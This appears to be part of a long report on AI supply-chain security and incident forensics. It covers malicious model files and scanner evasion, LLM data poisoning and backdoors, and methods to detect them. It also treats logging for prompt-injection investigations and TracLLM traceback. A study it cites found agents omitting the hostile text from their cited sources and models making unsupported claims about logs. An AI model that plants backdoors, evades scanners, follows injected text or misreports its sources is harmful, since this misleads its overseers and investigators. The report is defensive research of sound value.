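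Other formats carry similar risks. Some models made with TensorFlow, another library, can read files or open network connections when they run, using functions that harmless models also need. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a newer format that many had considered safe. Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models, added a scanner rule for it. Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the site still missed examples weeks later.

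### How scanners look for malware

Most scanners read a file without running it and compare the functions it would import with a list of dangerous ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, does this for pickle files, and ModelScan also covers several other formats. Such lists are never complete, because Python and its libraries offer many ways to do the same thing. They also cause false alarms, since harmless models use some of the listed functions.

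Restricted loading permits only approved functions and stops if the file calls any other. PyTorch now does this by default. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a tool that creates a separate list of approved functions for each library by analysing what that library's models need. A strict list can stop a harmless model from loading, and users may then switch the protection off.

Other tools load the model in an isolated environment and monitor what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which records the model's requests to the operating system and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less.

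Digregorio and colleagues built a similar tool, RE-MOAT, but it flags anything that isn't on a list of what models normally do. Loading a model and computing an answer involve little contact with the rest of the computer, so 27 entries were enough to cover three major libraries.

### Missed malware and false alarms

Ali and Case compared seven tools on a public collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. They also tested how many malicious models other tools would catch out of the 41 that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face.

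| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Share of the 41 Hugging Face models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of dangerous functions | 79 | 16 | 56% |
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| ModelAudit | Dangerous functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| Fickling | Analysis of the file against approved libraries | 2 | 252 | 80% |
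| PickleBall | Restricted loading | 84 | 51 | Not reported |
| DynaHug | Test run, compared with normal models | 84 | 252 | Could analyse only 12% |
| ModelShield | Test run, compared with harmful patterns | 47 | 0 | All, because it found them |

The last column favours ModelShield, because it leaves out any malicious models that ModelShield missed. Results also depend heavily on the files. In the test collection, Fickling couldn't read many of the PyTorch files and got nearly everything wrong, but it caught most of the malicious models from Hugging Face.

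ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (16 only printed a message), four were faulty or incomplete, nine needed software or a version of Windows that the test computer lacked, and one contained no malicious code at all. A company might still want to know about a file that only prints a message, because its creator has shown that opening it runs their code, and the next version could do something worse.

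Digregorio and colleagues installed the missing libraries, ran RE-MOAT on 334 files from the same collection, and reported no false positives or false negatives. They counted only behaviour meant to compromise the computer, so their result isn't directly comparable with ModelShield's.

Attackers succeed much more often when they design their files to get past scanners. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which five AI libraries load pickle files, and existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them. A set of attacks in the same study got past the best scanner 89% of the time. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested ten scanners with new attacks. One of these attacks escaped detection 63% of the time and also got past PyTorch's default restricted loading.

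Scanners can have flaws of their own. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in PickleScan* describes three that would have let malicious models through, and PickleScan's developer has fixed them. All three had a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*.

ModelShield caught all 29 published attack variants that Ali and Case tried, but none of the scanners that only read the file caught all 29. Disguising the malicious instructions doesn't help an attacker if the tool monitors what those instructions do when they run. But a test run can reveal only malware that acts during the test.

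### How much malware is on public sites?

Confirmed malware is rare. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between March and May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 3,500. Digregorio and colleagues ran 77,974 models from Hugging Face, and RE-MOAT flagged 23, or about one in 3,400. They confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Both rates leave out malware that stayed inactive.

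A single malicious model can still reach many people. Ali and Case found one that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It had been online undetected for three days, and users had downloaded it 108 times.

Scanners flag far more models than are confirmed to be malicious. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million collections of model files on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models (*4M Models Scanned*, 2025). If each collection holds one model, nearly 4% were flagged, more than a hundred times the rate of confirmed malware. The two rates come from different dates and methods, but most of the flagged models were probably harmless. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, also says that Hugging Face's checks produce many false alarms.

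As with prompt filters, a modest false positive rate causes trouble when real attacks are rare. PickleScan caught about 23 of the 41 malicious models. If it also flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, as it did in the test collection, it would raise about 9,200 false alarms alongside those 23 detections. The false positive rate for ordinary uploads may be lower, but people who see many false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

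### What a data-only format solves

A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Software that opens it copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to run. This removes the main problem with pickle, so nobody has to tell malicious instructions from harmless ones.

A model's numbers are useless without a program that computes with them. Common types of model use a program from an established library, but an unusual model may need code from its publisher, and a company that runs this code is again trusting a stranger. Digregorio and colleagues describe this as shifting trust to other components, and warn that flaws in the loading software can make even data formats dangerous.

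*SafePickle* (2026) observes that many people also keep using pickle because it is convenient and flexible. A company that needs a model for an email assistant has less reason to use pickle, because it can choose a common model in safetensors and refuse any extra code. It would then have little need for a malware scanner, but a safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

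In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported how few poisoned documents an attacker might need to install a backdoor, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish.

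With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, or about one document per billion tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

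Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. The experiment shows that a model can learn a rare association despite a huge amount of clean text. It doesn't show that 250 documents could teach an email assistant to forward contracts when it reads a certain phrase, since that is a more complicated behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. A developer could probably filter out documents full of gibberish, but examples of a subtler behaviour might look normal.

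Another of their experiments was closer to a useful attack. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. To do this to a real product, attackers would have to get examples into the developer's own fine-tuning data. It is less clear whether they could do that than whether they could plant text on public web pages.

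### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. When the scanner gives such a model only the markers that normally structure a chat, the model often reproduces parts of those examples, including the trigger.

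The scanner looks for strings that recur in this output and tests each as a possible trigger. One sign of a trigger is an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In this pattern, the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. Another sign is that the model's answers become much more predictable, because the trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it may also set off the backdoor.

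Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and that it flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner also recovered working triggers from most of the models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Anyone who wants to scan thousands of models would need a much larger test to measure that rate more precisely.

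The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company that uses a commercial model over the internet must rely on its provider to run it. The scanner also works best on fixed triggers with fixed outputs. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a trigger can be ordinary context, such as the current year in the developer's instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker may train a model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

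Not every backdoored model leaks its training examples, either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's extraction step on a model whose backdoor responded to a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed string. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

### Reading the model's activations

A backdoor may also show up in a model's activations when the trigger arrives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier tests of linear probes on models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. These probes are the kind of simple calculation that Anthropic uses in its misuse filters. When the probes compared a case where the backdoor was about to act with a normal case, they gave the backdoor case a higher score more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked even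 though they had been trained without the trigger.

Probes like these monitor a model in use, so they can't show that it is safe before a company installs it. They also need access to the model's activations. According to the same analysis, they may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor designed to avoid them.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts containing a backdoor trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoor was harmless and made the models continue English text in French or German. The researchers knew the trigger and used it to find the relevant activation patterns. Some patterns showed that the trigger was present but didn't control the response, while suppressing others stopped the backdoor. This could help an investigator find out what a suspicious prompt does to a model, but an investigator who has only the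 model would still have to find the trigger.

### Comparing a model with a trusted one

If a download is supposed to be an exact copy of a trusted model, a company can detect any change by comparing the weights. But many downloads are fine-tuned versions, whose weights differ for legitimate reasons. For these, a comparison shows how much the weights changed, but not whether anyone added a backdoor.

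Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead. They take a trusted public model, which may come from a different family, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then give both models a new prompt *x* and add up the differences over all layers:

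*s*(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*r*ₗ(*x*), *h*ₗ(*x*))]

Here *h*ₗ and *r*ₗ are the activations of the suspect and trusted models at layer *l*, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the trusted model did not learn to imitate.

One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this backdoor scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Across eight backdoors, the figure ranged from about 7 to 205. A company wouldn't know the trigger, but prompts on related subjects also scored higher than usual, so it could run a large, varied set of prompts and read those with the highest scores.

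To test this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how close to the top the relevant groups appeared. A perfect ranking would score 1. Their rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 for the eight backdoors, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

They had included some groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an artificial tag, and a backdoor with such a tag produced the lowest score. The method also produces a list of prompts for a person to read instead of a verdict, so its results can't be compared with Microsoft's detection rate. It requires both models' weights, a trusted model that is in fact clean, and about as much computing as a short round of fine-tuning.

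### What the TrojAI programme found

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors, or "trojans", in finished models. Research teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. The programme covered image recognition, language and other kinds of AI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

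Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best when the model is small and the defender has similar models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

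The programme also found "natural" trojans, which models develop by learning misleading shortcuts. For example, a model may associate cows with grass because most of its pictures of cows include grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it. Detecting one therefore reveals a real weakness but doesn't prove sabotage. To accuse a supplier, an investigator would need other evidence, such as records of the training data.

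Reese and colleagues report that detectors for one kind of AI often failed on another. They also found no way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. They call large language models a security crisis because the range of possible inputs and triggers makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Microsoft announced its scanner 12 days after that report's date, and the scanner's results suggest that the verdict is too pessimistic for simple backdoors. The scanner doesn't have to search every input, because the model's own output narrows the search. The verdict is more convincing for triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, which Reese and colleagues mention as newer attack methods.

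### What hashes and signatures prove

ETSI requires developers to publish hashes, which let a company confirm that the file it downloaded is the one the publisher hashed. But an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the model and its hash.

A digital signature prevents this as long as the publisher's key stays secret. The publisher uses that key to sign the file or its hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who replaces the file can't produce a valid signature for the new one.

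In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). A user with a model's hash from before the break-in could check that model for tampering without relying on the company's investigation.

Like a hash, a signature can't show that the model was clean to begin with. If training on poisoned web pages had given the model a backdoor, the developer might sign it without knowing. A dishonest developer could also sign a model they knew had a backdoor. An investigator could at least use the signature to identify whose key had signed the file. A hash also makes other people's tests more useful, because a company can confirm that its copy is the one they examined.

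## What evidence does an AI system leave for investigators?

Much of the evidence about an AI incident is lost within seconds unless someone has set up the system to record it. With good records, an investigator can usually establish what the system read and did. Finding out why is harder and may require evidence that only the model's developer holds.

### What an investigator of the email assistant needs

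Suppose the email assistant has sent a contract to an unknown address. The mail server's log would look the same if the user had sent it on purpose. To find out what happened, an investigator needs the records in the table below. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends logging most of them. The Coalition is a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open.

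| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The exact context of each call to the model | What the user asked for, and whether a stranger's text reached the model |
| The model's raw answers | Whether the model requested the action or other software caused it |
| Model version and settings | Which model to test, and whether it had recently changed |
| Retrieved documents, as they were at the time | Whether someone had planted or altered a file |
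| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | What left the company and where it went |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether the rules allowed the action and who approved it |
| Filter decisions, with scores and thresholds | Whether the filter checked the hostile text and how it scored it |
| Times and a shared session number | The order of events across the mail server, filter and assistant |

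A log that records "system and user actions", as ETSI requires, might still lack the first row, which matters most in prompt injection cases.

According to Microsoft's documentation, a Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record refers to the files and emails that Copilot accessed for a request and marks whether the user's prompt contained a jailbreak attempt. A newer version of the documentation adds a mark for prompt injection detected in a file or email, and details of any policy that blocked access. These marks help least when an attack succeeds, because an injection that the detector misses leaves the same mark as a harmless email.

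The log may also be incomplete. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to record certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Some of these actions concerned who could use an agent and whether logging was on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly let users read files without creating an audit entry until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that nothing happened. A company can test its log by performing a known action and checking that it appears.

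Many companies lack even basic records, according to Robert Saul, who leads an Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents. In his experience, customers don't have logs of prompts and answers, a history of model versions or a trace of what their agents decided, though he gives no figures for how common these gaps are. "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist," writes Saul (2026) in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*. Keeping the necessary records in advance is called forensic readiness.

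### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

An investigator who has the stranger's email could send it to the assistant again, but the result may differ even if nothing has changed, because the software draws each token partly at random. The conditions will probably have changed too. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the model version, its settings, the retrieved documents, the state of the tools and the provider's choice of which model handles a request. For example, if someone has moved the contract since the incident, the assistant may no longer find it.

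A harmless reply on a rerun therefore doesn't rule out the email as the cause of the leak. Repeating the test helps, but a rare leak may not appear even in many reruns. If the assistant leaks a contract in 4 of 200 reruns, the email can cause a leak under present conditions, though it may not have caused the original one.

The Coalition for Secure AI considers it essential to preserve the model's raw output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. A version name in a log is weaker evidence, because the provider may have updated the model without announcing it. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity calls the information needed for a rerun a "reproducibility envelope". In his abstract for a May 2026 workshop, included in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters,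 Panelists*, he warns that forensics collapses if nobody captured this information before the incident.

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the evidence that will disappear soonest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems:

1. the memory of the chips running the model
2. the assembled context
3. network traffic and tool calls in progress
4. the memory of the host computer
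5. logs of requests and answers
6. the searchable document store
7. the agent's saved traces and memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and its history

Investigators usually can't get the first few unless the company was already recording them. The last two are stable, but the developer usually holds them rather than the company that suffered the incident.

A hurried response can destroy evidence. To contain an attack on an assistant with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Either step could erase the attacker's text, so the coalition tells responders to make forensic copies first.

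### How access limits what an investigator can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their investigation process around what an investigator can access. They distinguish three levels of access, though real cases often mix them.

| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Weights, training data and internal records | Whether training or tampering explains the behaviour |
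| Grey-box | A company using another firm's model | Contexts, logs, document stores and tool calls, but not the weights | What the system read and did, and a probable route of attack |
| Black-box | A regulator or outside response team | Inputs, outputs and timing | That a pattern of behaviour exists, but rarely its cause |

The email assistant's owner has grey-box access if it rents a commercial model. If it downloaded an open-weight model instead, it would also have the weights, but probably not the training data.

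Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the causes an investigator should consider: data poisoning, a backdoor, prompt injection, a poisoned document store, a jailbreak, drift in the model's behaviour, and a compromised supplier or substituted model. They also include the possibility that there was no attack and the model produced something harmful while working normally. For example, the assistant might have confused two people with similar names. An investigator who finds a hostile instruction in the context has good evidence of prompt injection. If the context contains nothing suspicious, a backdoor and an ordinary error may look the same in the logs.

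The researchers invent a case to show how investigators' access affects their conclusions. A financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. The regulator can show only that the assistant behaved harmfully, and by then the provider has updated the model.

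The case is invented, so it can't show how often investigators would reach such conclusions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say nobody has yet evaluated their process on a set of real investigations. They also caution that methods for linking behaviour to training data provide indications rather than automatic proof. The ranking of access levels won't hold for every cause. For example, prompt injection leaves the weights unchanged, so investigators may learn more from the company's log of the hostile email than from anything in the model.

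For other causes, the company depends on the provider for evidence, and there is no standard way to request it. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the Act doesn't define a way to attest which version of a model was running. They advise outside investigators to ask for evidence early, before the provider changes the model.

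### Traces of models that run on a personal computer

When someone runs a model on their own computer, no provider has a record of the prompts, but the computer might. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three popular programs for running models locally: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. He installed each on Windows and Linux, entered ten prompts, shut the computer down normally and searched a copy of the disk.

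| Program | Recovered from the disk | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and answers, with times, model names and settings | Nothing from the test conversation |
| Ollama | All ten prompts typed at the command line | The model's answers; prompts sent by other programs |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started the program | Everything typed in an interactive session |

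LM Studio keeps conversations so that users can return to them. It may also keep text from attached documents, even after the user deletes the originals. This could help a company that suspects an employee of using a local model to process stolen files. With Ollama, the same company might learn what the employee asked but not what the model answered. For an interactive session in llama.cpp, the only evidence might be in the computer's working memory, which is lost when the computer shuts down.

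Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of program may indicate technical sophistication and awareness of forensic methods. This is weak evidence at best, because many people choose llama.cpp for its speed and low hardware requirements. A recovered prompt also doesn't prove who typed it.

The test conditions were also favourable, since nobody tried to hide anything. Murtuza tested versions from August 2025, and such programs sometimes change where they store data. An investigator with a newer version should repeat the test before concluding that a missing record was deleted.

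### Why a correct guess is not a finding

Reading long logs is tedious, so investigators may want a language model to do it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would report only what the records they were given supported.

The researchers started with 96 saved runs of agents in AgentDojo's simulated bank, half of them without an attack. They chose the runs without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. Sixty-four of the runs fitted their rules for selecting an action to investigate. They had asked the agent to explain itself before each tool call and to list the inputs it was relying on, using labels such as "in-3".

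In one case, an agent read a bill that contained an account number, then sent money to that account and cited "in-3" as its basis. An investigator might ask three things about the account number:

- Did it appear in the user's own request?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

The log shows that the bill contained the number. To tell whether the agent cited the bill, a reader must know what the label "in-3" refers to. A separate table links each label to a record. The researchers gave readers this table in one version of the test but not in another.

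Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the number, *B* the labels that the agent cited, and *m*(*b*) the record that the table gives for label *b*. The records that both contain the number and appear among the agent's citations are

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*}

In the bank example, *H* contains only the bill, *B* contains only "in-3", and the table links "in-3" to the bill, so the answer is the bill. Without the table, nobody can calculate *J*, because "in-3" might refer to the user's request instead.

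Sonnet named the correct bill both with and without the table. Anyone could check the answer when Sonnet had the table, but without it Sonnet was guessing.

Of the 64 cases, 36 didn't need the table, for example because no earlier record contained the value. The results for the other 28 were:

| Reader | Linking table | Correct and supported | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
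|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made 26 unsupported claims, but 22 of them matched the full record, so it would have done well on a test that checked only whether answers were correct. An investigator without the table can't tell those 22 claims from the other four. If the payment led to a court case, the other side could ask how the investigator knew what "in-3" meant, and the investigator would be unable to answer.

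Checking with another model wouldn't solve this. In 11 cases, both readers made the same correct but unsupported claim. They may have relied on the same clue, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The table mostly supported answers the readers were already giving. Across all 64 cases, it raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but raised the number justified by its evidence, including cases where it rightly declined to answer, from 26 to 49. Replacing the labels with random strings did not consistently help. Without the table, it cut Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

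Both readers still got 15 of the 64 cases wrong when they had the table and the original labels. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels got all 64 right, and returned no answer when the table was missing. An investigator should therefore use ordinary software for such lookups, and could use a language model to suggest where to look.

The agents' own explanations did not improve accuracy in another part of the study. Yun and colleagues added each agent's explanation and citations to the tool log, then asked which earlier records contained the value. Luna's correct answers fell from 60 to 55 of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63. These differences are too small to show that the explanations made the answers less accurate.

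The study used one simulated bank and no human investigators. The researchers removed the tables themselves, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them. Citations also show only what the agent said it relied on. In all four incidents that followed an attack in related tests, the agent left the hostile text off its list of sources for the first harmful action. Finding the text that caused an action is a separate problem, which researchers are trying to solve with automatic traceback.

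### What guidance on AI incidents recommends

The Coalition for Secure AI adapts NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61r3. It lists AI-specific tasks for each phase and provides sample procedures for attacks such as prompt injection and poisoned memory. In a short section on forensics, the coalition tells investigators to ask whether an attacker bypassed a safeguard or altered a prompt, and to collect logs from connected systems, such as databases and web servers. Its list of log fields doesn't include a table linking an agent's citations to records, so a company could follow the list and still be unable to interpret a citation such as "in-3".

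NIST's own work on AI incidents is at an earlier stage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's May workshop, proposes two categories of incident. One covers attacks that compromise an AI system's security, including prompt injection. The other covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a criminal's use of a chatbot or a false answer in a critical setting. NIST planned to update its existing practices for the first category and write recommendations for the second. The slides left open whether the existing guidance was sufficient.

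Nelson (2026) co-wrote the 800-61 guide, and in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* he asks which real incidents would justify changing the guide. He points out that when only the attacker uses AI, for example to write a more convincing phishing email, the incident falls outside the working definition of an attack on AI. The victim may have no AI records to keep, so ordinary guidance could be enough.

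NIST's categories could help decide which team or regulator should handle a case, but they are hard to apply at the start. A leaked contract could result from an attack or a malfunction, and an investigator needs the same records to find out which. For now, the Coalition's list is more useful to a company deciding what to log. The advice on evidence from NIST, NSA and CISA excludes incidents caused mainly by prompt injection, so it is less relevant to the email assistant.

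### Full logs, privacy and stored secrets

A complete log of the email assistant would contain much of the company's mail and everything the staff had asked. Murtuza warns that a history of prompts can reveal more than a private diary, because people use models to work through unfinished thoughts. If an employee asks the assistant to help word a message about an illness, the log keeps the drafts along with the mention of the illness. An intruder who got into the log might obtain far more than the contract the company was worried about.

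Logs can also contain passwords and access keys. If a colleague emails a password and the assistant reads the message, the password enters the log and may remain there after the user deletes the email. Software can remove secrets before storing the text, but this might also remove evidence of what an attacker stole. One compromise is to replace each secret with a code that is the same wherever the secret appears, so that an investigator can see that a password in an email later appeared in an outgoing message.

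Microsoft Copilot's audit logs contain times, users and references to files, but investigators must get the full text of prompts and answers from other tools, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. This lets an investigator see which emails the assistant opened without giving everyone who can read the log access to those emails. But if someone has deleted a hostile email, investigators may be unable to retrieve it from the reference. A stored hash could confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the same message, but couldn't restore the text.

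Searching a log of model calls and controlling who can read it would probably cost more than storing it. Suppose 1,000 employees each make 50 requests a day, each request takes ten calls to the model, and each call has a context of 80 kilobytes, or about 20,000 tokens. The contexts would fill 40 gigabytes a day, or 7.2 terabytes in 180 days. Each call includes most of the previous one, so software could save space by storing the repeated text once.

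The Coalition for Secure AI recommends privacy controls for prompt logs and says companies should decide during system design how long to keep data. Saul adds that companies should keep records at least as long as they usually take to detect an incident. Microsoft says Copilot's audit logs last 180 days by default, so a company that discovered a leak after seven months could find the relevant entries gone.

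A company could keep brief records for a year or more and full contexts for a few weeks, keeping the contexts longer for any request that sent data outside the company. This would preserve the context in which the assistant sent the contract. It could still lose the record of how a slower attack began, if a stranger's email altered the assistant's memory months earlier and no data left the company that day. Keeping a full history of changes to the memory would help, and would take much less space than keeping every context.

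A log that includes full contexts also preserves the attacker's instructions. If an investigator asks an AI tool to summarise the log, those instructions enter the tool's context. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target such tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

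## Can an investigator trace an attack to the text that caused it?

In tests, traceback tools usually find the planted text behind a bad output, even among hundreds of harmless passages. They need a saved copy of the model's context. Tracing also starts only after someone notices a problem, so a false summary that nobody questions won't be traced. Once the text is found, an investigator still needs other evidence to find out who planted it.

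### Why removing one passage at a time can fail

Suppose a user asks the email assistant for a supplier's account number and gets a false one. The context consists of the request and *n* passages from emails and files. An investigator wants to find the few passages, perhaps five, that contributed most to the answer.

If the answer contains something distinctive, such as an account number, the investigator should first search the context for it with ordinary software. A search is less useful if the output is only "yes" or a favourable review, or if many passages contain the same number. In those cases, the investigator can run the model on different sets of passages. Let *v*(*R*) be the probability that the model gives the bad answer when its context contains only the passages in *R*.

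The obvious test is to remove each passage in turn and see how far this probability falls. Suppose passages A and B both contain the false number, and either is enough to produce the false answer. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other is still there, so the test identifies neither. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same instruction five times in long documents and found that this test identified only 13% to 18% of the malicious passages.

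Testing each passage alone would work here, but it can fail if an attack needs two passages together. For example, one email might tell the assistant to use the number in the latest notice, and another might contain a false notice. Neither email would produce the false answer by itself.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both cases. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each passage with the change in probability when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit:

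φ(*i*) = Σ [|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*R*)]

The sum covers every set *R* that leaves out passage *i*, and the factorial factor is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in *R* come before *i*. Passages A, B and C can be ordered in six ways. If either A or B alone is enough for the attack, whichever comes first gets all the credit in that order. A comes before B in three of the six orders, so A and B each score 1/2 and C scores 0. If the attack needs both A and B, the later one gets the credit instead, but the scores are the same.

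Testing every possible set of passages would take too much computation, since a context with 200 passages has 2^200 sets, or about 10^60. Researchers therefore try a small random sample of orderings of the passages, but each ordering still takes about 200 runs of the model. For stories averaging 18,409 words, 20 random orderings took more than 70 minutes per answer on a server with four powerful graphics processors.

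### TracLLM divides the context and discards most of it

TracLLM reduces this cost by scoring groups of passages. With 200 passages and five to find, it works as follows:

1. It divides the context into eight groups of 25 passages.
2. It scores each group as if the group were a single passage.
3. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It splits each remaining group in half and scores the halves, repeating this until five single passages are left.

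This takes six rounds. With 20 random orders per round, the Shapley calculation needs about 1,160 runs of the model instead of 4,000, and the later runs are faster because the context is shorter. On the long stories, TracLLM took about 11 minutes and was slightly more accurate than the full calculation.

Wang and colleagues also made TracLLM average only the top 20% of a group's credits, because a passage that works together with another gets no credit in many orders. The tool scores each group in the two simpler ways as well, by removing it and by testing it alone, and uses the highest of the three scores.

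The researchers tested TracLLM mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. When each long document contained five planted instructions, 94% to 98% of the passages TracLLM reported were malicious, and it found 77% to 84% of all the malicious passages. It couldn't find them all because some instructions ran across two passages and it reported only five passages. Testing each passage alone did almost as well and took about five seconds, since each instruction was enough to cause the attack by itself. TracLLM was much better when an attack needed two texts together. In one such test, it found 95% of the malicious texts, compared with 14% for testing passages alone.

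TracLLM always returns the requested number of passages, even if fewer are malicious. In tests with only one planted instruction, it found 93% of the malicious passages, but 76% of the passages it reported were harmless, so a passage's presence on the list is only a reason to examine it. An investigator can check the result by removing the reported passages and running the model again. In tests with three planted instructions, removing them cut the attack success rate from 77–96% to 3% or less.

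TracLLM uses the probability of a given answer, which many commercial services don't provide. With those services, it can instead compare the wording of new answers with the original one.

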